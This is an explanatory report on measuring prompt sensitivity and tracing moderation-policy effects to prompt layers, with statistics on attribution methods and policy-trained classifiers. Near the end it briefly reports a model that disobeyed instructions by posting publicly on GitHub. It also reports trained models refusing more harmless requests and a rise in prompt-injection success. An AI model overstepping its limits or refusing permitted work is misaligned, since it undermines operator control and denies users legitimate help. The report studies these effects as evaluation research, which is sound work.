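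PromptEval tests only a small share of the possible combinations of prompt and question, chosen so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often. It then fits a statistical model that researchers also use for school exams. Each prompt *i* has a quality, *θᵢ*, and each question *j* has a difficulty, *βⱼ*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *βⱼ*))

A prompt with a quality of 2 would have an 88% chance of success on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 50% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. PromptEval uses real results where it has them and fills in the rest with these predictions. On the MMLU exam, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts with only as many runs as it takes to test two prompts in full. If the forum had 100 wordings and 1,000 posts, that would mean 2,000 runs instead of 100,000. The median takes the fewest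 runs to estimate, and extreme percentiles take more.

The formula assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, which Sadrieh's results contradict. PromptEval can therefore estimate overall accuracy well without showing which posts would get a different label.

The number of wordings needed depends on how much their scores vary. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating this number from a random sample of rewordings. As a rough guide, if accuracy has a standard deviation of three points across wordings, it takes about 35 random wordings to estimate the average to within one point with 95% confidence.

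### Stable but useless

A model that flags every post has a flip rate of zero, an entropy of zero, no spread and a perfect consistency of 1. If 20 of the forum's 100 test posts break the policy, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 20%, and using it would remove every post on the forum that follows the policy.

A model can get a good sensitivity score partly by failing consistently. On a programming test, Zhuo and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a PromptSensiScore of 0.10 and GPT-4o a score of 0.15, where lower means less sensitive. Yet Llama solved only 55% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 80%. When they compared GPT-4o with a larger Llama 3 model, the Llama model tended to fail on hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts and not others. These occasional successes partly explain GPT-4o's higher score.

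By measuring accuracy, the staff would catch the model that flags everything, but not one that ignores the policy and happens to give answers that match it. To catch that one, they also need to measure steerability. They could write ten versions of the old policy and ten of the policy that protects public figures. A model that is both stable and steerable would allow the insult to the mayor under all ten old versions and flag it under all ten new ones.

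## How can a change in judgment be traced to one layer of the stack?

Suppose the forum's staff change two layers at once. They reword the policy page to have the model flag any post resembling the examples, and they replace the example posts with milder insults. The share of posts flagged rises from 10% to 35%. To find the cause, they test each change separately on the same posts.

| | Old examples | New examples |
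|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 10% | 13% |
| New wording | 12% | 35% |

The new wording alone adds 2 points and the new examples alone add 3. Added together, these effects would give a rate of 15%, which is 20 points below the rate with both changes. The gap arises because each change depends on the other. The new wording tells the model to judge posts by their resemblance to the examples, so it had little effect with the old examples, which were so severe that few posts resembled them. The new examples had little effect with the old wording because it didn't tell the model to go by resemblance.

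Working backwards from the new prompt overstates the total change instead. Restoring only the old wording lowers the rate from 35% to 13%, a drop of 22 points, and restoring only the old examples lowers it to 12%, a drop of 23 points. These drops add up to 45 points, although the whole rise was only 25. All four effects are correct, but each is the effect of changing one layer while the other stays at either its old or its new version.

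*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same point about ablation, which means removing a component and rerunning the test. If a search tool helps an agent only when a summariser shortens its results, removing the tool shows what it contributes with the summariser, but not without it. Jarmak still thinks a series of single changes is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. For two layers, the single changes plus the original and final prompts cover every combination, so the staff can see that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. For three or more layers, these tests leave some combinations untested.

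Testing each change alone can also miss affected posts. 12% of posts are flagged with one change and 13% with the other, so the two tests together flag at most 25% of posts. At least 10% of posts are therefore flagged with both changes but with neither alone.

### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen versions of each layer. The main effect of a layer is the average effect of changing it, across the versions of the other layers. The interaction between two layers measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the version of the other.

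wording: [(12 − 10) + (35 − 13)] / 2 = 12 points

examples: [(13 − 10) + (35 − 12)] / 2 = 13 points

interaction: (35 − 13) − (12 − 10) = 20 points

The new wording therefore adds 20 more points with the new examples than with the old ones. Some statistical software halves this figure and reports 10. With an interaction this large, the main effect describes neither case well, and the staff learn more from the separate effects of 2 and 22 points.

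Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If the staff tested each combination on a separate sample of 100 posts, the standard error would be 3.7 points for either main effect and 7.3 for the interaction. It would take four times as many posts to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effects. Using the same posts for every combination, as the staff did, usually reduces both standard errors.

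Gupta and Tanwisuth used this kind of crossed design to vary the priority and clarity of a system prompt. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses two layers by combining two versions of a system prompt with the presence or absence of four features of the user's message, such as personal insults and denial of reality, giving 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three output formats, three assigned personas and three levels of urgency, because earlier studies had examined each separately.

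*Brittlebench* provides direct evidence that changes to a prompt can interact. The researchers applied pairs of changes, such as typing errors and stray characters, to exam questions for Qwen3 8B. Pairs generally reduced accuracy more than single changes did, with losses of up to about 45%, and one change rarely offset another. The order of the changes also affected the result. All the changes were to one layer, the question, so the results don't show how often separate layers interact.

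Some parts of a prompt hardly matter. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a prompt for detecting gratitude in social media posts and estimated that using alternative sentences to describe the source of the text or the task changed F1 by about 0.01 at most.

### Dividing the change among the layers

The forum may want to divide the 25-point rise between the two layers, perhaps because different teams maintain them. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, credit each layer with its average effect over the possible orders of the changes. The wording adds 2 points if it changes first and 22 if it changes second, so its credit is 12. The examples add 3 points if they change first and 23 if they change second, so their credit is 13. The credits always add up to the total change.

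*Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) applies the general formula to prompts. If *v*(*S*) is the flagging rate when only the layers in set *S* are new, and there are *n* layers, then:

credit of layer *i* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum covers every set *S* of layers that leaves out layer *i*, |*S*| is the number of layers in *S*, and C is the number of such sets with |*S*| layers. Shapley values equal the main effects when there are two layers, but can differ from them when there are three or more. Suppose there are three layers and the rate rises by 12 points only when all three are new. Each layer's Shapley value is then 4 points and its main effect is 3, so the main effects add up to only 9 of the 12 points.

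A credit is an edit's share of the total change, and it does not predict what would happen if the staff undid only that edit. The wording's credit is 12 points, but restoring the old wording would lower the rate by 22. Credits can also cancel out. If a new system prompt has a credit of +10 and a new tool description has a credit of −10, the total change is zero even though both layers matter. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which divides a prompt about choosing flights into 49 components, therefore adds up the credits ignoring their signs when it compares groups of components.

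Another approach suits layers with many possible versions, such as ten wordings and ten sets of examples, where there is no single change from old to new. Sobol indices give the share of the variance in the output that each layer accounts for:

share of layer *i* = variance of the average output for each version of layer *i* / total variance

For the forum, suppose all four combinations are equally common. The average rate is 17.5%, and the variance of the four rates around it is 103.25. The average is 11.5% with the old wording and 23.5% with the new wording. The variance of these two averages is 6² = 36, so the wording's share is 36 / 103.25 = 34.9%. Averaging by examples instead gives rates of 11% and 24%, a variance of 42.25 and a share of 40.9%. The remaining 24.2% comes from the interaction between wording and examples. A total index adds the interaction to each layer's own share, which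 gives 59.1% for wording and 65.1% for examples. The total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

These shares depend on how often each version occurs. If the old wording appeared in nine out of ten prompts, and each set of examples in half of all prompts, the wording's share would be 46% and the examples' only 22%. The shares also don't measure the size of the effects, since they would be the same if all the differences between the four rates were a tenth as large.

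| Method | Wording | Examples | Interaction | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 2 points | 3 points | Not estimated | To check quickly whether a layer has any effect in the current stack |
| Factorial contrasts | 12 points | 13 points | 20 points | To find out whether the effect of one edit depends on another |
| Shapley values | 12 points | 13 points | Divided between the layers | To account for the whole of a known change |
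| Sobol indices | 34.9% | 40.9% | 24.2% | To rank layers that each have many versions |

Testing every combination of texts provides the data for all of these methods. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into positions, each with one or more alternative texts, runs every combination, and analyses the texts together in a regression.

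### Stacks with many layers

When each layer has an old and a new version, the number of combinations doubles with each added layer. A coding agent with eight layers has 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and each would need a full set of test cases. A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that the most important effects can still be estimated.

The saving has a cost called aliasing, where a design can't tell two effects apart. Suppose the forum also has an old and a new system prompt, and that the new one has no effect at all. The staff test four of the eight combinations:

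| System prompt | Wording | Examples | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Old | Old | 10% |
| Old | New | Old | 12% |
| Old | Old | New | 13% |
| New | New | New | 35% |

The average rate is 22.5% with the new system prompt and 12.5% with the old one, so the staff would conclude that the new system prompt adds 10 points. That difference comes from the interaction between wording and examples, which this design can't distinguish from the effect of the system prompt. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) recommends such a small design only if interactions between pairs of factors are negligible. It advises choosing fractions that confuse main effects only with more complex interactions, on the assumption that few effects are large.

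Resolution V designs keep all main effects and pairwise interactions separate from one another. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses one to study five changes to how small models are built and trained, and needs 16 of the 32 combinations. Eight factors need 64 of 256. In simulations with eight factors, *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) compared a 64-run design of this kind with a simpler method that picks combinations at random. The average squared error was 0.14 for the Resolution V design and 0.16 for the random method, a small difference compared with the variation between trials. An organisation could therefore switch each layer at random for every run and lose little precision.

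A computer program can choose which combinations to test when layers have more than two versions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a plan for testing systems that retrieve documents for a model, covers eight design choices, which can be combined in 30,720 ways. Its program selected 242 of these combinations, enough to estimate 232 quantities, with only ten spare runs for estimating random error.

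All fractional designs assume that interactions among three or more layers are small, which may be false for prompts. Qin and colleagues found that, among interactions between individual words, the most complex were the most sensitive to small changes in a template and the simplest were the most stable. It isn't known whether the same pattern holds for layers, which are much larger units than words.

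### Separating cases, prompts and noise

A comparison of flagging rates doesn't show which posts changed or whether they would have changed anyway. *Brittlebench* splits the variance into differences between cases, differences between prompts, and run-to-run noise.

Let *Y* be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *D* be the case, *P* the version of the prompt and *R* the run. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, and the vertical bar means "given". The law of total variance first separates the noise:

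Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *D*, *P*)]

The last term is the variance between runs of the same prompt on the same case. Applying the law again to the other term separates cases from prompts:

Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*]) = Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*] | *D*)]

The total variance is therefore the sum of three parts:

- **Case difficulty**, Var(E[*Y* | *D*]): some cases are easier than others under every prompt.
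- **Prompt sensitivity**, E[Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*] | *D*)]: the average result on a given case changes with the prompt.
- **Run-to-run noise**, E[Var(*Y* | *D*, *P*)]: the result changes although the case and the prompt stay the same.

The formula also works if *Y* is 1 for "flag" and 0 for "allow". Suppose the model judges four posts many times under each of two wordings.

| Post | Flagged under wording A | Flagged under wording B |
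|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | Always |
| 2 | Never | Never |
| 3 | Always | Never |
| 4 | Half the time | Half the time |

The total variance is 0.25. Differences between the posts account for half of it. Wording accounts for a quarter, all of it from post 3, and noise accounts for the remaining quarter, all of it from post 4. If the staff instead ran many such wordings once each, they couldn't tell post 4's random changes from the effect of wording, and wording's share would appear to be about 50%.

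That limitation applies to the study's own results, because the researchers ran each version of each question only once. The share of variance they attribute to the prompt therefore includes noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. The share was about half for most of the open models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It was over half on the MMLU and GPQA exams, while case difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four. A single change to the questions altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

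These shares of variance can make the changes in answers seem larger than they are. A model that is right 79% of the time has a variance of 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.166. If a quarter of that comes from the prompt, two randomly chosen versions of the prompt will produce one right answer and one wrong answer on 2 × 0.25 × 0.166, or about 8%, of questions. The shares also depend on how severe the prompt changes are. The standard setting for typing errors gave each word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, which damages the text far more than a normal policy edit would.

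The prompt's share doesn't show which layer caused a change, because the formula treats the whole prompt as one factor. It also doesn't distinguish versions that are worse on every case from versions that help on some cases and hurt on others. To trace a change to one layer, the staff would need to pair each version of the wording with each set of examples, run every combination several times on every post, and calculate a separate share for each layer and each interaction between layers.

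### Purpose and phrasing

Some of the variation between prompts is wanted, such as a new decision on the post about the mayor once the policy protects public figures. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, separate the effect of what a user wants from the effect of how the user phrases it. They divide the variance in a model's answers into three shares that add up to 1:

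purpose sensitivity + articulation sensitivity + model uncertainty = 1

Purpose sensitivity is the share of the variation in outputs due to changes in the prompt's meaning, articulation sensitivity is the share due to changes in its phrasing, and model uncertainty is the variation that remains when the same prompt is repeated. For the forum, purpose sensitivity measures steerability and articulation sensitivity measures prompt sensitivity.

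Suppose the staff write ten versions of the old policy and ten of the extended one. The model flags the post about the mayor under one of the old versions and eight of the new ones, and it makes the same decision every time it is given the same version. The policy change usually has the intended effect, but purpose and phrasing each account for about half of the variance in the decisions.

Kunievsky and Evans tested five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks about travel, health, logistics, finance and social planning. In one task, the models had to say how many trucks a user should rent for a given number of boxes. Each task had three values, such as three numbers of boxes, and 50 phrasings produced by back-translation. They collected 50 answers to each prompt, or 7,500 per task.

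Model uncertainty accounted for the largest share of the variance for every model, unsurprisingly, since the questions left a lot open. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was generally the most responsive to purpose but also slightly more sensitive to phrasing than the smaller models. On the truck task, phrasing explained only about 0.4% of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the number of boxes hardly affected that model's answers either, so its stability across phrasings had little value.

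The purpose share depends on which meanings the researchers compare. Comparing 10 boxes with 500 would produce a larger share than comparing 10 with 12. The share also doesn't reflect whether the answers are right, so a model that flagged the mayor post under the old policy and allowed it under the new one would get a high share even if the policies called for the reverse. The staff should calculate it only for posts whose correct decision changes, and check that the model's decisions change in the right direction. These decisions are categories rather than numbers, and Kunievsky and Evans provide an entropy-based version of the measure for such cases.

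### Shares of what?

Readers can mistake a small share for evidence that a layer has no effect. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) asked five models to score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They used 16 rating scales, which varied in length (four lengths from 3 to 21 points), in whether they used whole numbers or decimals, and in whether they included negative numbers. They also used two prompting strategies, with and without a detailed rubric.

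To compare scales, the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale shifted scores by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). They call the shift in scores numerical sensitivity and the change of category semantic sensitivity. They then calculated how much of the variation in each came from different sources.

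| Source | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompting strategy | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

These are shares of the variation among 1,200 estimates of sensitivity, not among the scores themselves. The last row therefore means that changing the scale moved the scores about as much with a rubric as without one, though the rubric may still have changed the scores. An organisation can't expect detailed criteria to fix a problem caused by the scale.

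Some of the numerical sensitivity is unavoidable. A model that gives a text 0.3 on a decimal scale has to choose 0 or 0.5 on a three-point scale. If scores were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured for that change. On 21-point scales, rounding would explain only about 0.013 of the 0.078 they measured.

The interaction between scale design and task accounted for another 16.0% of semantic sensitivity. Toxicity scores were especially sensitive to negative numbers, possibly because models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint. If the forum asks for a severity score, a scale from 0 to 10 is therefore safer than one from −5 to 5.

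### Removing a layer

If the forum's staff delete the example posts, they also shorten the prompt and move the policy closer to the post the model has to judge, and either side effect could change the decision. As a control, the staff can replace the examples with neutral text of the same length, such as a history of the forum. If the model flags 35% of posts with the examples, 30% with the neutral text and 24% with neither, the content of the examples accounts for 5 of the 11 percentage points, and the presence of extra text accounts for the other 6.

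Jarmak warns that deleting a skill changes both the agent's guidance and the length of its prompt, so either could explain a change in its behavior. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varies length as a separate factor in an experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, to distinguish the effects of the roles assigned in the prompt from the effect of a longer text.

No filler is certain to be neutral. In *Brittlebench*, adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points, while adding five line breaks to each end lowered it by only 3.3 points. The staff should try at least two fillers and check that they give similar results.

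If an agent uses a layer only when needed, testers also have to check that the agent used it. In one of Jarmak's candidate tasks for testing a tool, the agent ran for 41 turns without calling the tool, so the task could not show whether the tool helped. Testers should set the rule for excluding such tasks before they see the results, or they may drop tasks because the results were unfavorable. Net scores can also hide what a layer does. Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama (2026) of nearly 6,000 runs, in which the best skills helped mainly by causing fewer new failures on tasks the agent could already do.

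### Small samples

Long agent tasks are expensive to repeat, so tests of individual prompt layers often use few runs. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2. For every decision, software rebuilt the agent's prompt from five layers: fixed instructions, the format of legal actions, the game's rules, summaries of earlier games and strategy skills. The agent played ten games under each of five conditions.

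| Condition | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no skills or summaries | 3 |
| Full prompt, no skills or summaries | 4 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people and summaries | 6 |

The number of wins was three without skills and six with them, but a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the conditions were equally good (p ≈ 0.37). Combining the conditions gives 7 wins in 20 games without skills and 18 in 30 with them, a difference that could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.148). The prompts that produced three and six wins also differed in more than skills. Adding skills to the full prompt raised the number of wins only from four to six.

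Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not statistically significant. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the experiment would need about 42 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about twice as many games in each of four conditions.

The effect of a layer may also depend on the model. The researchers gave other models the skills and summaries from Gemini 3.1 Pro's games. Qwen 3.6's average game score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any.

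### Production stacks

Few published studies appear to decompose the complete stack of a working product. *AgenticSTS* comes fairly close because it separates five layers, but it is a research system for a game, and it didn't test every combination. For example, it never tested the summaries without the skills, so it can't show whether the summaries would help on their own. Other studies vary parts of a single layer or cross only two layers. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies Sobol indices to components inside a model, which is a different problem from tracing an effect to a layer of text.

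Usually no single party controls the whole stack. The forum can't remove the platform's hidden default instructions or replace them with neutral text, so its estimates, including the 20-point interaction, apply only to the version in use during the test.

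## What makes a written policy hold better than a prompt alone?

If a model misapplies a policy, an organisation can rewrite the text, switch to a model trained to apply written policies, or enforce the rule with ordinary software. Most organisations try rewriting first because it is the cheapest option.

### Writing the policy for a model

Willner and Chakrabarti gave early advice on this in 2024, based on their own trials. They recommend Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, because training data contains a lot of it. They also advise defining each key term once and reusing it. If a hate speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. They suggest that each category state what it excludes as well as what it includes, usually with the exclusions first. The forum could begin its harassment rule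 by saying that harsh criticism of an argument is not an insult.

They compare a policy's categories to a series of sieves, because a model tends to put a text in the first category that fits. They therefore suggest moving a category earlier in the policy if missing a violation would be serious, which biases the model towards choosing that category. In signal detection terms, this probably shifts the criterion more than it improves discrimination, so the forum should expect more false alarms as well as fewer missed violations.

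OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives similar advice for the company's moderation model. It recommends separate sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples, with four to six short examples of borderline cases. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and to state which rule applies when two conflict. OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page. That length is hard to reconcile with Willner and Chakrabarti's approach, which they say can produce repetitive documents that take a lot of work to maintain.

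A well-organised policy removes some ambiguity but leaves the model's defaults in place. Willner and Chakrabarti give no measurements for their individual tips, so the forum would have to test them on its own posts.

### Automatic rewriting

Software can also rewrite prompts. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 instructions, used a language model to write ten variants of each, and had another model score the answers. Prompts that scored consistently well tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They then built an agent that adds both to a user's prompt, and tested it on six kinds of task with 2,000 samples each.

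On code writing, the agent cut the standard deviation of scores by 40.7%, from 3.24 to 1.92. The paper calls the 40.7% a reduction in variance, but variance is the square of the standard deviation and fell by about 65%. These scores measured how much an answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer. When an LLM judge scored the code instead, the standard deviation fell by 40.4% and the average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 out of 100.

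The spread narrowed on all six tasks, but the judge's average score fell on two, from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health questions.

Part of the stability comes from decisions the agent makes for the user. In one example, it rewrites a request for a function that sorts a list, specifying that the function should use QuickSort, a particular sorting method, and return a new list. The answers vary less because the task is narrower, but the user never asked for QuickSort. In a policy, an addition like this would be a new rule. If a rewriting agent expanded "insults" into "profanity and name-calling", the forum's model might answer more consistently while enforcing a policy the staff had not chosen. Xie and colleagues did not test policy judgments.

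### Training a model to read the policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, on examples that make it hard to succeed by default behaviour alone. Chakrabarti and Willner, its lead developers, work at Zentropi, a company that provides content classification tools. Their method, contradictory example training, works as follows:

1. The team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity.
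2. They wrote four more versions of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict, in different words. For some subjects, they also made three to five small variations of every version, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. Such a subject ended up with about 15 to 25 policies.
3. They labelled the same texts under each policy, using software built on GPT-4 and checking disputed labels by hand. A procedure called Binocular Labeling helped them find and fix ambiguous wording.
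4. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on sets of policy, text and correct label. The finished model answers with a single token, 0 or 1.

Suppose the training data include five policies, and the post calling the mayor a lying toad breaks three of them. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer under all five, so it can be right in at most three cases. A model has to use the policy text to do better.

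The model could still learn a shortcut, such as recognising a strict policy from its general tone. The small variations make this harder, because two policies can then differ only by one deleted group that changes the correct label.

The method needs policies precise enough for independent readers to reach almost the same decisions, which the team defines as agreement of at least 0.9 in F1. A ban on "unwelcome" posts would probably be too vague to reach that level. If the labels followed no clear rule, the model could again do well by guessing from general norms.

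The team tested CoPE on texts and policy versions that it had not seen in training. The table shows results in percent.

| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 | 93 | 91 | 97 | 78 | 87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 78 | 84 |
| Toxicity | 93 | 87 | 90 | 64 | 89 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 95 | 72 | 82 |
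| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 84 | 93 | 88 |
| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 100 | 17 | 30 |

The gap on harassment is the largest, but it may reflect a threshold that was too high rather than a misunderstanding of the policy, since everything GPT-4o flagged was a violation but it flagged only 17% of the violations. The toxicity result is better evidence for the training method. The team defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation, and more than a third of the texts GPT-4o flagged did not meet that definition.

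CoPE's developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on their own data and against a general-purpose model that was already old. CoPE was also trained on labels produced the same way as the test labels, so it may have learned the labellers' habits as well as how to read a policy. On Ethos, the one outside dataset in the table, it only tied with GPT-4o. Two classifiers with fixed definitions of harm scored 82% and 83% there, so that test barely separated the models.

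### The second version and newer rivals

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a model card from May 2026, compares a new version of CoPE with more recent models, again on the company's own test set. CoPE-B is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 26B. The card also includes results for Gemma without that fine-tuning, which makes its effect easier to isolate. The table shows F1 scores.

| Subject | Gemma 4 before training | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 |
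|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Drugs | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Training raised the average by five points, but scores fell on drugs and sexual content. CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxicity, and without that subject both models average about 0.81. GPT-5.4 caught every toxic text, but 59% of the texts it flagged were acceptable under Zentropi's unusual definition. This suggests that such training helps most when a policy uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. On harassment, where CoPE had beaten GPT-4o by 43 points, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead.

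These differences are uncertain because the test sets seem to be small. Judging by the recall figures, the toxicity, violence and drugs sets each contain only about 30 to 40 violations, so classifying one violation differently would change recall by around three points.

How a policy is written still matters with a trained model. On sexual content, the original CoPE scored 0.95 and CoPE-B scored 0.81. Zentropi says a better-matched policy can fix this. It advises customers to revise policies written for the older model, since the best phrasing may have changed, and to recalibrate any confidence thresholds. An organisation that upgrades therefore has to retest its policies. The model card doesn't report flip rates for reworded policies.

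### Reasoning about the policy first

CoPE answers immediately, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the policy in writing before it gives a label. The policy goes in the system prompt and the post in the user's message. The organisation can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high, and can ask the model to give the number of the rule that applies and briefly explain its decision. Moderators can check the explanation, though it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

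In OpenAI's own tests, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored about three F1 points higher than gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. Zentropi tested both the smaller, 20-billion-parameter version and gpt-oss-20b, the ordinary model OpenAI built it from. Safeguard training raised average F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Precision rose from 0.65 to 0.70, but recall fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The trained model was therefore more cautious about flagging, and some of the F1 gain may come from a shifted threshold.

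OpenAI reports that putting several policies in one prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy. To save computing power, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out potentially relevant content, then sends only that content to its reasoning model.

This arrangement can miss violations at either step. If the small classifier forwards 95% of violations and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The small classifier therefore needs very high recall, even if it also forwards many innocent posts.

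### Building fixed rules into a small filter

A company whose rules rarely change can train a filter on the rules themselves. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) did this in *SGM* for 17 rules on topics such as safety, religion, diet and financial advice. They needed no human-written examples. Language models wrote user questions with compliant and rule-breaking answers, and a panel of models scored each answer from 1 to 5 against every rule. The researchers then trained two small models, with 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, to predict the scores.

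They compared these filters with open models of up to 72 billion parameters that received the rules in a prompt. They measured AUC, the chance that a compliant answer scores higher than a rule-breaking one. With one rule per prompt, the best prompted model reached 0.92. With all 17 rules in one prompt, the best reached 0.86, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.84 to 0.71. The larger filter scored 0.99 whether it handled the rules separately or together.

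One of the study's example rules prohibits pork, but prompted models often gave high compliance scores to a lasagna recipe that recommended pork. Fatehkia and colleagues attribute this to general cooking norms in the models' training.

The filters had an advantage in this comparison because their training and test data came from the same process, so they could learn how the panel of models tended to score. The prompted models were also from 2024. On publicly available safety tests, which used data from elsewhere, the larger filter averaged an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the best existing filter. Unlike CoPE, these filters don't read the policy when they judge a text, so every new rule requires new data and more training.

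### Training models to put the right instruction first

None of these methods determines what a model should do when a user contradicts the system prompt. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models on such conflicts. They started with about 7,200 tasks in which the system prompt sets a rule that software can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections of the answer. In half of them, another model rewrote the user's request to contradict the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting.

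During training, the model reasons about how the two instructions relate and then answers. A program checks whether the answer follows the system prompt and rewards the model if it does. Over many attempts, the model becomes more likely to reason in ways that lead to a reward.

The researchers also tried a much simpler remedy. They added a three-sentence hint to the system prompt, telling the model to think about the relationship between the instructions and give the system prompt precedence. The table shows scores on the conflict tasks from *IHEval*.

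| Model | Reasoning only | With the hint | With the hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

Training helped the smaller models a lot. For the strongest one, the hint alone added 20 points and training added only another 1.5. The prompt also accounted for most of the gain when Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on realistic conflicts published by OpenAI. Adding the hint and OpenAI's usage policy raised compliance from 74.3% to 86.6%, and training raised it further to 89.7%.

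Qwen3 8B scored 63.5 on *IHEval* when its training tasks included conflicts and 54.0 when they did not. A version trained to imitate a larger model's answers reached 65.3, but its score on the MMLU exam fell from about 81% to 68%. Training with rewards left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

Training with rewards also has drawbacks. The trained models use more tokens to reason before they answer, and most of them refused slightly more harmless requests. Qwen3.6 answered 96.4% of harmless requests after training, down from 98.8%, while the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 38.2% to 24.0%. Phi-4-mini became much more helpful on a test of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in the input), but the attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time, up from 39.5%.

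### Rules that software enforces

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that disobeyed its instructions during a long-running task by posting publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Better training makes such a failure less likely, but software that checks every action before it happens and blocks any attempt to post doesn't depend on the model obeying.

With policy as code, a separate program checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules, then either carries it out or blocks it. The same action under the same conditions always gets the same decision, however the prompt is worded. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models obeyed a written ban on all tools only about half the time, but a developer can enforce that ban by not connecting the tools.

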